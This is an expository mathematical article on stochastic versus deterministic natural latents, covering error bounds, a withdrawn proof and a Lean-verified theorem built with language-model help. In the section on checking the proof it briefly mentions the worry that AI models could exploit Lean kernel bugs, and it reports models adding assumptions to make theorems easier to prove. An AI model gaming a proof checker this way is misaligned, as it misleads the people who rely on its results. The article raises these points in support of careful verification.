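Wentworth and Lorell also considered keeping KL but summing over the latent first, so that the error would depend only on predictions about the observables. A commenter pointed out that every latent would then have zero redundancy error, because summing P[X,Y]P[Λ|X] over all values of Λ gives P[X,Y]. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form did not work.

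Harwood and Gillen still used KL errors when they looked for another way to get from stochastic to deterministic latents. The counterexamples did not rule this out, because they concern only what happens when we redraw a latent. In the example with two strings, the copy latent is already a good deterministic latent, even though its errors do not stay small when we redraw it.

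## How close can simple deterministic latents come to the best stochastic one?

Every pair of observables has a constant latent and two copy latents, one for each observable. All three are functions of the observables, and each has only one nonzero error.

| Latent | Mediation error | H(Λ given X) | H(Λ given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | I(X;Y) | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | H(X given Y) |
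| Copy of Y | 0 | H(Y given X) | 0 |

So for any joint distribution, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most

min[ I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) ].

Harwood and Gillen give this bound in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. It holds whether we add the three errors or take the largest, since two of them are zero.

They also consider arbitrary functions f(X,Y). Once X is known, f depends only on Y, so H(f|X) ≤ H(Y|X), and likewise H(f|Y) ≤ H(X|Y). The mediation error of such a function can exceed I(X;Y), although they claim it cannot. For example, if X and Y are independent fair bits and f records whether they differ, I(X;Y) is zero, but the mediation error is 1 bit because f and X together determine Y. The bound above does not depend on their claim.

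A result from cryptography narrows down where a stochastic latent can do better. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, study the triples of errors

( I(Λ;Y|X), I(Λ;X|Y), I(X;Y|Λ) )

that latents can reach. They call the set of these triples, together with all worse ones, the region of tension. It is convex, because we can toss a coin to choose between two latents and record the choice in the new latent, whose errors are then averages of the old ones. The constant and copy latents lie on the three axes. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that if we require any two of the errors to be exactly zero, some deterministic latent makes the third as small as any stochastic latent can. A stochastic latent therefore gains nothing unless it spreads its error over at least two conditions.

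### The binary source at q = 0.11

In the doubly symmetric binary source at q = 0.11, no function of the two bits has a lower total error than the 0.50 bits of the constant and copy latents. The four possible pairs form a 2×2 table in which each row and each column has probability 1/2. Each row where a function takes two different values adds h(q)/2 to H(Λ|X), and each such column adds h(q)/2 to H(Λ|Y). A circuit of the four cells crosses each row and each column once. A function that is not constant must change value at least twice on this circuit, so its redundancy errors total at least h(q). The best function therefore has a total error of exactly min[h(q), 1 − h(q)].

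Now let Λ be a random bit. When X and Y are equal, Λ agrees with them with probability 0.95, and when they differ, Λ is a fair coin toss. Λ then equals X with probability

0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.9005,

so H(Λ|X) = h(0.9005) ≈ 0.467 bits. Given both observables, the remaining entropy is 0.89 × h(0.95) + 0.11 ≈ 0.365 bits. The difference, about 0.10 bits, is the redundancy error for each observable.

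For the mediation error, it helps to have an identity that follows from the chain rule and holds for every latent:

I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) − I(Λ;X,Y).

Here Λ carries 1 − 0.365 = 0.635 bits about the pair, so the mediation error is about 0.50 + 0.205 − 0.635 = 0.07 bits. The total error is 0.275 bits. The best deterministic latent has an error of 0.50 bits, which is 0.50/0.275 ≈ 1.82 times as large.

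The hidden bit W, whose errors total 0.36 bits, has the same form. It matches X and Y with probability 0.996 when they are equal and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when they differ. Lowering that probability from 0.996 to 0.95 raises the mediation error from 0 to 0.07 bits but cuts each redundancy error from 0.18 to 0.10 bits.

We can also build the new latent from simple deterministic ones. It copies X with probability 0.45, copies Y with probability 0.45, and outputs a constant 0 or a constant 1 with probability 0.05 each. If the latent also recorded which of these four rules produced the bit, its errors would be averages of the rules' errors, and the total would again be 0.50 bits. Leaving out the record lowers the total by 0.225 bits, because someone who sees X and Λ can no longer tell whether a mismatch between them reveals Y or is just noise.

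### The numerical searches

Harwood and Gillen found this latent by numerical optimisation in late 2025. They fixed a distribution P[X,Y] and searched over P[Λ|X,Y] twice, once to minimise total stochastic error and once to minimise total deterministic error. In the families they tried, the deterministic total never seemed to exceed twice the stochastic one.

Their January 2026 post gives the details for fair bits. The joint table has 1/4 + δ in each of the two cells where X and Y agree and 1/4 − δ in each of the other two, so X and Y differ with probability q = 1/2 − 2δ. For δ below 1/8, the optimiser always returned pure noise, which is equivalent to the constant latent. Above 1/8, it returned a latent like the one just described. Λ is a fair coin toss when X and Y differ, and when they are equal it agrees with them with probability t, the only free parameter.

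The total error of this family has a short formula. Let u = (1−q)t + q/2 be the probability that Λ equals X. Then

total stochastic error = 4h(u) − 3(1−q)h(t) − 3q − h(q).

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

( u/(1−u) )⁴ = ( t/(1−t) )³.

Multiplying out gives a degree-seven polynomial in t. One root is always t = 1/2, the pure-noise latent, and dividing it out leaves a degree-six polynomial. Harwood and Gillen likewise report the optimum as a root of a degree-six polynomial, which they found with Mathematica. At q = 0.11, the optimal t is about 0.949. Pure noise stops being a minimum when q falls below 1/4 (δ = 1/8).

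| q | Best deterministic total | Optimal t | Total at that t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0114 | almost 1 | 0.0102 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.999 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.987 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.949 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.905 | 0.281 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 1 |

The post gives a peak ratio of 1.81792 at δ = 0.194986, where h(q) is exactly half a bit and the best deterministic latent therefore switches from a copy to the constant. For very small q, the stochastic latent saves only about q bits out of an error of roughly q log(1/q), so the ratio falls slowly towards 1.

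For fair bits, the post calculates the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives and shows that any small change to the latent increases the total error, so the latent is a local minimum. Harwood and Gillen believe that it is also the global minimum but have not shown it. To show it, they would have to find every other point where the gradient vanishes and check that its error is larger. They would also have to consider latents with more than two values, since Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran show only that |X||Y| + 2 values are enough, which is six for a pair of bits. A better stochastic latent would push the ratio above 1.82.

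For biased bits, the evidence is only numerical. Changing the marginal probabilities altered the curves but did not seem to increase the ratio. When the marginals are far from 1/2, the simple minimum no longer gives the best deterministic error exactly, although it is still not very loose.

For observables with three values each, Harwood and Gillen ran a nested search. The outer loop varied the 3×3 table of probabilities using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one. For each table, the inner loop looked for the best stochastic and the best deterministic latent. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but only because the inner loop had stopped at a poor local minimum.

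If the optimiser gets stuck in a local minimum and misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio looks too high, and someone is likely to check it. Missing the best stochastic latent makes the ratio look too low, so a real counterexample could go unnoticed. The 3×3 result shows that the search was incomplete. A 3×3 table with almost no probability in its third row and column is practically a 2×2 table, so the true maximum for 3×3 tables is at least 1.818.

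Harwood and Gillen called their results "moderately strong evidence" for the general conjecture. Lorell's theorem later confirmed the conjecture with a much larger constant. However, a computer-checked lower bound of 1.948 on the best possible constant shows that 1.82 is not the worst case.

### A test family from the bounty thread

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a good stochastic natural latent always implies a good deterministic one. An example in the comments on that offer seemed to give a much larger ratio. It has three hidden bits, S, T and N. S is 1 with probability p. T copies S with probability r and is otherwise a fresh draw from the same distribution. N is an independent fair bit. The observables are X = S ⊕ N and Y = T ⊕ N, where ⊕ gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match. The candidate latent is N.

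The commenter first wrote that X and Y are independent given N, but another reader pointed out that they are not, because S and T are correlated. The commenter agreed and recalculated, defining a latent's error as the largest of its three errors. At p = 0.9 and r = 0.44, the constant latent, copies of the hidden bits and of the observables, and a few XOR combinations each had a deterministic error more than five times the stochastic error of N.

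This distribution is the binary source again. X and Y are fair bits that differ exactly when S and T do, which happens with probability 0.56 × 0.18 ≈ 0.101. When X and Y are equal, the latent N takes the opposite value with probability 0.945, and when they differ, N is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With its labels 0 and 1 swapped, N is almost the same as the latent that Harwood and Gillen's optimiser later found.

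N has redundancy errors of 0.091 bits each and a mediation error of 0.089 bits. The best deterministic latent on the commenter's list is N itself, whose largest error is h(0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits, or 5.1 times 0.091. The commenter then found that the latent "X and Y are both 1" lowers the ratio to about 2.5. This latent splits the redundancy error evenly between X and Y, so its largest error is half that of a copy.

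If we add the errors instead, N has a total of 0.271 bits and a copy has 0.472, a ratio of 1.74. The commenter reported that a random search over the hidden bits easily found other distributions with ratios above 5 between largest errors, even with the "both are 1" and "at least one is 1" latents allowed. The total of three errors is at most three times the largest, so a ratio of 5 between largest errors guarantees only that the ratio between totals is at least 5/3. Those examples are therefore compatible with the ratios near 1.8 in the later searches.

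### Why the simple bound cannot prove the general theorem

The binary source suggests a proof strategy. Some deterministic latent has an error of at most min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]. If every stochastic latent had an error of at least 1/n of that minimum, for some fixed n, then no stochastic latent could beat the best deterministic one by more than a factor of n.

Harwood and Gillen tried to prove such a lower bound by contradiction. They assumed that all three stochastic errors were below 1/n of the minimum and looked for a proof that any two of these inequalities rule out the third, but did not find one.

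A commenter on the post explained why no such proof can exist. Let X and Y be strings of 2k bits. Their first k bits are the same in both strings, and the remaining bits are independent, with every bit fair. The shared prefix is an exact natural latent, and a deterministic one. But the strings share k bits of information, and each has k further bits that the other does not reveal, so

I(X;Y) = H(X|Y) = H(Y|X) = k.

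The minimum is k bits and the best stochastic error is zero. Harwood and Gillen accepted the objection. The example shows that a constant or a copy is not always good enough, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because the prefix is deterministic.

An example with two single bits could not have shown this problem. By the criterion for exact natural latents, two bits have such a latent only if they are independent or each determines the other, and in both cases one of the three terms is zero.

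We can try to improve the bound by using better versions of the three latents, which the axis intercepts of the region of tension suggest. We replace the constant with the common part, and before copying X, we merge values of X that give the same conditional distribution for Y. In the example, all three improved latents reduce to the shared prefix, and the bound falls to zero.

But this repair fails under small amounts of noise. Let (X₁,Y₁) be a binary source with q = 0.001 and (X₂,Y₂) an independent one with q = 0.45. Take X = (X₁,X₂) and Y = (Y₁,Y₂). Every cell of the joint table is positive, so the common part is constant, and every value of X gives a different distribution for Y, so no values can be merged. The constant latent and both copies have errors of about 1 bit. The latent Λ = X₁ has a redundancy error of h(0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits, because Y₁ almost determines it, and a mediation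 error of 1 − h(0.45) ≈ 0.007 bits from the weakly related second pair. Its total of 0.019 bits is more than fifty times smaller than the bound, and more extreme values of q make the gap as large as we like. A general proof has to use latents that copy some parts of the observables and leave out others.

### Other routes to a lower bound

Harwood and Gillen also tried to use the fact that a random latent is often a mixture of deterministic ones. Suppose the latent follows one rule with probability a and another with probability 1 − a, without recording which. When we predict the latent from X alone, the predicted distribution is the same mixture of the two rules' predictions. KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so the redundancy error of the mixture is at most the weighted average of the two rules' errors.

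This is an upper bound on the stochastic error, and the proof needs a lower bound. In the example at q = 0.11, the average redundancy error of the four rules is 0.225 bits per observable, and the error of the mixture is 0.10. So they looked at "reverse Jensen" inequalities, which limit how far below the average a mixture can fall. The results had the form

stochastic error ≥ k × (deterministic error) − c,

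with positive constants k and c. Dividing by the stochastic error gives a bound of (1/k)(1 + c/ε) on the ratio, where ε is the stochastic error. As ε goes to zero, that bound goes to infinity, and small errors are the ones that matter most.

For the redundancy errors alone, the subtracted constant is unavoidable. An example is a latent that copies X with probability 1/2 and the opposite of X with probability 1/2. Each of these two rules has a redundancy error of H(X|Y) on its own, but their mixture is pure noise and has none. The mixture has a mediation error instead, because noise explains none of the dependence between X and Y. But the mixing argument does not work for mediation, because the product of the mixed conditional distributions P[X|Λ] and P[Y|Λ] is not a mixture of the separate products. Harwood and Gillen noted that they would still have had to deal with mediation.

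A related theorem for individual strings also has an additive term. In *Clustering with Respect to the Information Distance*, Romashchenko (2021) shows that if any two of three strings share little information given the third, a short program can extract their common information from each of them, up to a logarithmic term.

Daniel C suggested a more direct way to look for the deterministic latent. Given a stochastic latent Λ, find a function Λ′ of the observables that carries the same amount of information about X, about Y and about the pair:

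I(Λ′;X) = I(Λ;X), I(Λ′;Y) = I(Λ;Y), H(Λ′) = I(Λ;X,Y).

The identity for the mediation error involves only these quantities and I(X;Y), so Λ and Λ′ have equal mediation errors. For redundancy, Daniel C derived a bound of 2ε by splitting the information into unique, shared and synergistic parts. The chain rule gives more:

H(Λ′|X) = H(Λ′) − I(Λ′;X) = I(Λ;X,Y) − I(Λ;X) = I(Λ;Y|X).

The deterministic errors of Λ′ would therefore equal the stochastic errors of Λ. Such a function does not always exist, since the ratio reaches 1.82 for the binary source. At q = 0.11, the best stochastic latent carries about 0.63 bits of information about the pair, and no function of two bits with these probabilities has that entropy. The function with the closest entropy, 0.61 bits, distinguishes the two cases where X and Y differ but merges the two where they agree. Its mediation error is 0.89 bits.

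Daniel C's practical recipe was to fix the entropy of Λ′ at I(Λ;X,Y) and then maximise I(Λ′;X) + I(Λ′;Y). For functions of a given entropy H(Λ′), this is the right quantity to maximise, because the total deterministic error is

I(X;Y) + 3H(Λ′) − 2[ I(Λ′;X) + I(Λ′;Y) ].

With a finite table, though, the entropy can take only certain values, so we must let the three amounts of information change slightly. If they change by at most a fixed multiple of ε, the errors of Λ′ are also at most a fixed multiple of ε. Conversely, any latent with small errors carries close to I(X;Y) bits about X, about Y and about the pair, so any good deterministic latent nearly preserves all three amounts. Finding a function that nearly preserves them is therefore as hard as the original problem.

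## Does a stochastic natural latent always imply a deterministic one?

In the searches on small tables, the best deterministic latent never did much worse than the best stochastic one. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured in April 2025 that this holds in general, and offered $500 for a proof. They wanted a proof that if some latent over two observables has all three stochastic errors at most ε, then some latent, possibly a very different one, has all three deterministic errors at most roughly ε. A bound of 2ε or 3ε would win the prize, and they would use their judgement for much larger bounds.

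The bound also had to go to zero as ε does and hold for both small and large ε, which ruled out expansions that work only near zero. A counterexample could earn part of the bounty, depending on how much hope it left for similar conjectures.

The hard part is finding one factor that works for every distribution, because any single table of probabilities has its own factor. If the table has an exact natural latent, the component label has zero error under both definitions. If it has none, the lowest total error of any stochastic latent is positive, and dividing the constant latent's error by it gives a finite factor. The conjecture is that a single upper limit holds for all these factors, however many values X and Y can take.

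### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty themselves four months later with the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof assumes that every combination of values of X, Y and Λ has positive probability.

The proof starts by redrawing the latent from Y, which makes I(Λ;X|Y) exactly zero. By the ninefold claim about redrawing, I(Λ;Y|X) is then at most 9ε. For the mediation error, Wentworth and Lorell used a symmetry. Each of the three conditions requires one of the variables X, Y and Λ to separate the other two, so any of the three can play the part of the latent. Also,

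P[X,Y] · P[Λ|Y] = P[Y,Λ] · P[X|Y],

so redrawing Λ from Y gives the same joint distribution as keeping Λ and redrawing X from Y. If we treat X as a latent over the pair (Y,Λ), the ninefold claim limits the mediation error to 9ε as well.

The next step is to improve this latent until it is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other latent lowers one of its errors without raising another. The error that is already zero cannot rise along the way, so it stays at zero. To find out what such a latent looks like, Wentworth and Lorell treated it as the minimum of a weighted sum,

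a·I(X;Y|Λ) + b·I(Λ;Y|X) + c·I(Λ;X|Y).

At a minimum, a small change in P[λ|x,y] cannot lower the sum. Take two latent values λ and λ′ that are both possible given y. If Λ depends on the observables only through Y, the first-order condition simplifies to

(a + b) log( P[x|λ] / P[x|λ′] ) = b log( P[y|λ] / P[y|λ′] ).

The left side does not depend on y and the right side does not depend on x, so both are constant. P[x|λ] is therefore the same multiple of P[x|λ′] for every x. Both distributions sum to 1, so the multiple is 1 and the distributions over X are the same.

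We can therefore merge λ and λ′. Merging leaves the mediation error unchanged, because both values lead to the same predictions about X, and it cannot raise the redundancy errors, because a coarser latent adds no information. After we merge every such pair, each y is compatible with only one latent value, so the latent is a function of Y. Its entropy given both observables is zero, so its deterministic errors equal its stochastic ones. The result would be a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 9ε, 9ε and 0.

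### What failed, and what is left

The ninefold claim is false, and the proof uses it twice. In the example with two random strings, redrawing the copy latent raises both the mediation error and a redundancy error to 19.9 bits, so replacing the nine with a larger constant would not make the claim true.

The rest of the argument has a gap too. Wentworth and Lorell had noticed that numerically optimised latents often lacked the structure the proof needs, and they took exact redundancy to be the condition that guarantees it. The doubly symmetric binary source shows that it does not. At q = 0.11, let Λ be a copy of Y that further noise flips with probability 0.11. Λ depends only on Y, so one redundancy error is zero. The other redundancy error and the mediation error are both

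h(0.196) − h(0.11) ≈ 0.21 bits.

No function of Y does as well as Λ on both mediation and redundancy, although the merging argument implies that one should. Y is a single bit, so its only functions are the constant, which has a mediation error of 0.50 bits, and the copy, which has a redundancy error of 0.50 bits.

A Pareto-optimal latent does minimise some weighted sum of the errors, but some of the weights may be zero. Here a and b must both be zero, so the first-order condition reduces to 0 = 0. To see why they must be zero, let Λ also depend slightly on X, by an amount t. This raises the error that was zero only in proportion to t², but it can lower the other two in proportion to t. If a or b were positive, a small enough t would therefore lower the weighted sum, however large c is.

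The merging argument is still valid for a latent that satisfies one redundancy condition exactly and minimises a weighted sum in which a or b is positive. But we cannot assume that an arbitrary stochastic latent leads to such a latent, so even a sound theorem about redrawing would not have completed the proof.

The withdrawal also weakened the case for using deterministic latents. Wentworth and Lorell recall that an earlier version of their paper used only stochastic latents because they worried that deterministic ones were too special to apply to real systems. The August 2025 proof seemed to remove that worry. The theorems in their rebuilt paper do not depend on the proof, but its withdrawal made it unclear again how many systems those theorems cover.

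### The theorem of August 2026

Harwood and Gillen wrote in January 2026 that the conjecture still felt within reach, and that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two. Lorell settled it on 11 August 2026 by publishing a proof of the following theorem.

There is a number C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) ]

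for every latent Λ. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771.

The theorem does not assume that all probabilities are positive. It also provides a single Γ that works for every Λ, whereas the bounty required only a Γ for each Λ. For finite observables, the stronger form follows from the weaker one, because a finite table has only finitely many functions, up to relabelling. The function with the lowest total error does at least as well as any Γ chosen for a particular Λ.

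Lorell's theorem compares total errors, while the bounty limited each error separately. If every stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so every deterministic error of Γ is at most 3Cε. The original constant therefore gives a factor of 5,313 for each error, but Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for two or three.

### How the proof was made and checked

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. These included autoformalisation, in which a model translates ordinary mathematics into such a language. The announcement did not include a written proof. Lorell joked that the proof was "not suitable for even impolite human company", and had not studied closely how it worked.

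Other people had tried the same approach without success. One researcher spent around two weeks prompting Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The model produced a similar result with a large constant, but then found and fixed dozens of flaws in its argument. The researcher then pushed it to write the proof in Lean, but gave up after another week. Without a proof checker, it was hard to tell how much of such an argument was sound.

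Lean's guarantee depends on a small program called the kernel, which must accept every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers also recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share the same bug. In 2026, AI models found a number of bugs in the kernel and other checkers, which raised the worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless someone told it to, and has since written a checker that is formally proved correct.

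A sound kernel guarantees only that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to check that it is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a valid Lean proof does not necessarily show that the written proof it was based on is correct, because a model can change the meaning as it translates. Lorell's theorem had no written proof to mistranslate, so the open question was whether its statement and definitions were right.

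If the formal statement had mistakenly allowed C to depend on the distribution, it would have been true for the simple reason given above, and even a correct proof would not have answered the question. One reader of the announcement had also seen models add assumptions to a theorem to make it easier to prove.

The best evidence against such a slip comes from the same reader, who had written a formal version of the conjecture before Lorell's announcement and without AI. The reader proved this version using Lorell's files and a little connecting code, then checked the result with Comparator, a tool that is less likely than Lean's ordinary check to accept an invalid proof. So to accept the theorem, we need to trust the reader's statement of the problem and the checking software, but not any text written by a model.

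Later improvements need the same care. When a contributor lowered the constant to 698, another reader had an AI model audit the files. The model rebuilt the whole project in 8,734 steps and found only Lean's three standard axioms and no use of "sorry", the keyword that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof. But it also found that only one theorem in the files had the new constant, while the two main theorems still had 1771.

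### How small can the constant be?

Contributors, again working with language models, quickly lowered the constant C from 1771 to 698, then to 517, and to 96 by late August 2026. A later Lean proof gives C < 7. It combines the work of several people in one completely rewritten argument and comes with a blueprint, a readable outline of the proof linked to the code.

A single distribution can prove a lower bound on C. Lorell's tests had suggested a true value of about 1.84, close to the largest ratio that Harwood and Gillen found. Other contributors soon found distributions with larger ratios, which raised the lower bound to 1.938, 1.948 and 1.96. An explicit distribution built on a circle of 30 points has a ratio above 2, so C is greater than 2, although one contributor had wondered whether it was exactly 2. The proof uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks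 strict upper and lower limits for every quantity, but it is not in Lean.

The best constant therefore lies between 2 and 7. For observables that are single bits, a contributor proved, both in Lean and in writing, that a factor of 2 is enough. So observables with more values can require a larger constant than bits do, which helps explain why searches on 2×2 tables underestimated it.

### When is the bound informative?

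To apply the theorem, we find any latent with a small total stochastic error and multiply that total by C, which gives a limit on the deterministic total. The table shows this limit for two stochastic totals. The last column shows the stochastic total at which the limit reaches 0.5 bits.

| C | Limit for a total of 0.001 bits | Limit for a total of 0.01 bits | Total at which the limit is 0.5 bits |
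|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 1.77 | 17.7 | 0.0003 |
| 698 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.0007 |
| 96 | 0.096 | 0.96 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Suppose the observables share one bit of information. The constant latent then has an error of 1 bit, so a useful guarantee must be well below that. With C = 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a good deterministic latent, with a total error of at most 0.096 bits. If the stochastic latent's total error is 0.01 bits, the bound rises to 0.96 bits, hardly better than the constant latent. With C = 7, that bound falls to 0.07 bits.

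More generally, the theorem is useful only if its limit is lower than the errors of the constant latent and both copies. For single bits, at least one of these simple latents has an error of at most 0.5 bits, because the constant latent's error, I(X;Y), and the error of copying X, H(X|Y), add up to H(X), which is at most 1 bit. On the binary source at q = 0.11, the stochastic latent with a total error of 0.275 bits gives a limit of about 1.9 bits even with C = 7, nearly four times the error of a copy.

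The theorem's limit is not much more useful for the 32 coins. The whole label has a stochastic total of about 0.9 bits, which gives a limit of 86 bits with C = 96 and 6.3 bits with C = 7. The constant latent has an error of 2.9 bits, so the theorem would improve on it only if C were below about 3.2.

The theorem does help when the batches of tosses are long enough. If a coin's bias can take any value between 0 and 1, the exact bias has a total stochastic error that settles near 1 bit as the batches grow, but its deterministic error is infinite. By the theorem, some function of the two head counts has a total deterministic error of at most about C bits, however long the batches are. The constant latent's error is the information that two batches of n tosses share, about ½ log n − 1.1 bits, which keeps growing with n. It exceeds the theorem's bound at around 75,000 tosses per batch if C = 7,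 but only at more than 10^58 if C = 96.

When the limit is small, the stronger guarantees for deterministic latents apply. Let s be the stochastic total of Λ. The total error of Γ is at most Cs, so by the inequality for mediators and redunds, any variable M that mediates between X and Y satisfies

H(Γ|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + C·s.

An agent with only a stochastic natural latent can therefore switch to Γ, and any good mediator that another agent uses will nearly determine Γ. At s = 0.001 and C = 7, an exact mediator leaves at most 0.007 bits of uncertainty about Γ. The switch multiplies the error bound by C, and it requires finding Γ.

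### Why a short proof has been hard to find

We can prove the earlier theorems with a few lines of entropy algebra because they compare variables that we already have. Here we have to construct a new variable. If an exact natural latent exists, we can construct one from the zeros in the table. But in a table for long batches of coin tosses, nothing marks where one group of biases should end and the next begin. Wherever we put the boundary, some coins have biases close to it, and the two batches from such a coin may fall on opposite sides.

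The best deterministic latent can also change abruptly when the distribution changes slightly. One participant in the bounty thread studied two tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is either k or 1 − k, with equal chances. The hidden bias is a good latent when k is near 0, and a constant latent is better when k is near ½. Their largest errors are equal, at about 0.4 bits, when k ≈ 0.08. The participant tried several rules for building a latent from the distribution, but none switched at the right point. A rule that varies smoothly with the probabilities cannot make such a jump.

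The version of the proof with C = 698 uses maximal correlation, the quantity in Witsenhausen's test for a common part, and Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products. One reader of the announcement asked whether the lack of a short proof was a sign of a missing theory or of an unnatural conjecture. Lorell did not know, but hoped that a simpler proof would help answer the question. Lorell also expected a nearly optimal constant to be more informative than a loose one, because a proof that gives 500 when the best constant is near 2 probably uses steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem.

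A constructive proof would give a method for computing Γ. For finite observables, we can already find the best Γ by trying every way of grouping the cells of the table, but the number of groupings grows fast. A 2×2 table has 15 groupings, a 3×3 table has 21,147, and a 4×4 table has about 10 billion. The head counts for the 32 coins form a table with 40,401 cells, so an exhaustive search is infeasible.

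The theorem does narrow the search when we already have a good stochastic latent. Taking M = Λ in the last inequality gives

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ (C + 1)·s,

so a good Γ is nearly a function of Λ. This supports an idea that several people tried in the bounty thread, which was to merge latent values that lead to similar predictions. In a comment on the 2025 proof, a reader imagined a room whose temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. The suggested deterministic latent had just two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest. Another reader pointed out that this works only if goose pimples appear at nearly the same temperatures as the fog. A general method would have to find the right groups without being told which signals to compare, and decide how many groups to keep.

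## Can mediation and redundancy be bounded separately?

Lorell's theorem bounds the total error of the function Γ, but not the split between mediation and redundancy. Suppose Λ mediates exactly and has redundancy errors that add up to 0.01 bits. With C = 7, the total error of Γ is at most 0.07 bits, but all of it could be mediation error. In that case, Γ would leave some of the dependence between X and Y unexplained, even though Λ explains all of it.

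Simplifying a latent often reduces the redundancy errors but increases the mediation error. In the 32-coin example from the comments on *$500 Bounty Problem*, keeping only the first bit of the label nearly removes the redundancy errors but leaves most of the dependence unexplained. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, since the guarantee about redunds needs a small mediation error and the guarantee about mediators needs small redundancy errors.

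In the discussion of Lorell's announcement, one participant therefore asked for a stronger theorem, which would keep the mediation error at or below that of Λ and limit only the growth in redundancy error. Write med(Λ) for the mediation error and red(Λ) for the sum of the two redundancy errors. For a function of the observables, the stochastic and deterministic versions of red are equal. The participant wanted a number K such that, for every distribution and every latent Λ, some function Γ satisfies

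med(Γ) ≤ med(Λ) and red(Γ) ≤ K · red(Λ).

The withdrawn proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* also bounded each error separately, but by a multiple of the largest stochastic error, so it would not have given this result even if it had been valid.

### Revealing X some of the time

The stronger statement is false. Another reader posted a counterexample, produced by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, that uses the doubly symmetric binary source. For a chosen λ between 0 and 1, an independent coin toss sets the latent Λ equal to X with probability λ and to a blank symbol otherwise.

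When Λ reveals X, no dependence between X and Y remains. When it is blank, all of it remains, so

I(X;Y|Λ) = (1−λ) · I(X;Y).

Someone who already has X learns nothing about Y from Λ, so I(Λ;Y|X) = 0. Someone who has only Y learns X with probability λ, which resolves H(X|Y) = h(q) bits of uncertainty:

I(Λ;X|Y) = λ · h(q).

Now look for a function Γ with a mediation error of at most (1−λ)·I(X;Y). The constant latent has a mediation error of I(X;Y), which is too large for any positive λ. Every other function has a redundancy error of at least h(q), by the earlier argument about the circuit of four cells, and a copy of X attains this minimum. The redundancy error therefore grows by a factor of

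h(q) / (λ·h(q)) = 1/λ,

which has no upper limit.

At q = 0.11 and λ = 0.1, the stochastic latent has a mediation error of 0.45 bits and a redundancy error of 0.05 bits. Any function with a mediation error of 0.45 bits or less has a redundancy error of at least 0.50 bits, which is at least ten times as large. But the stochastic latent's total error is 0.50 bits for every λ, the same as the best deterministic total.

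### Why a coin toss makes the difference

The region of stochastic errors that Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran study is convex because any two latents can be combined into one by choosing between them with a coin toss and recording the result. Deterministic latents are functions of X and Y, so they can't include a coin toss. When X and Y are one bit each, there are only 15 such functions, up to relabelling, so deterministic latents give at most 15 points. The table lists some pairs of errors at q = 0.11, in bits.

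| Latent | Function of X and Y? | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| X with probability 0.1, otherwise blank | no | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X with probability 0.5, otherwise blank | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best latent from the numerical searches | no | 0.07 | 0.205 |
| "X and Y are both 1" | yes | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| Copy of X | yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hidden bit W | no | 0 | 0.36 |

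The two latents with a blank lie on the straight line between the constant and the copy, where no functions lie. Revealing the latent from the numerical searches instead of X does better still. Revealing it 10% of the time gives a mediation error of about 0.46 bits and a redundancy error of about 0.02 bits. A function that mediates equally well has about 24 times the redundancy error.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes the latent's entropy as the quantity that controls this trade-off. As the entropy gradually rises, the mediation error falls and the redundancy errors increase. On a small table, though, a function's entropy cannot rise gradually. At q = 0.11, its smallest nonzero value is 0.31 bits.

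A recorded coin toss gives no advantage when the errors are added, with or without weights, because an average of several totals cannot be lower than the lowest of them. A stochastic latent can have a lower sum of errors than every function only if the toss is unrecorded, as it is for the latents in the numerical searches.

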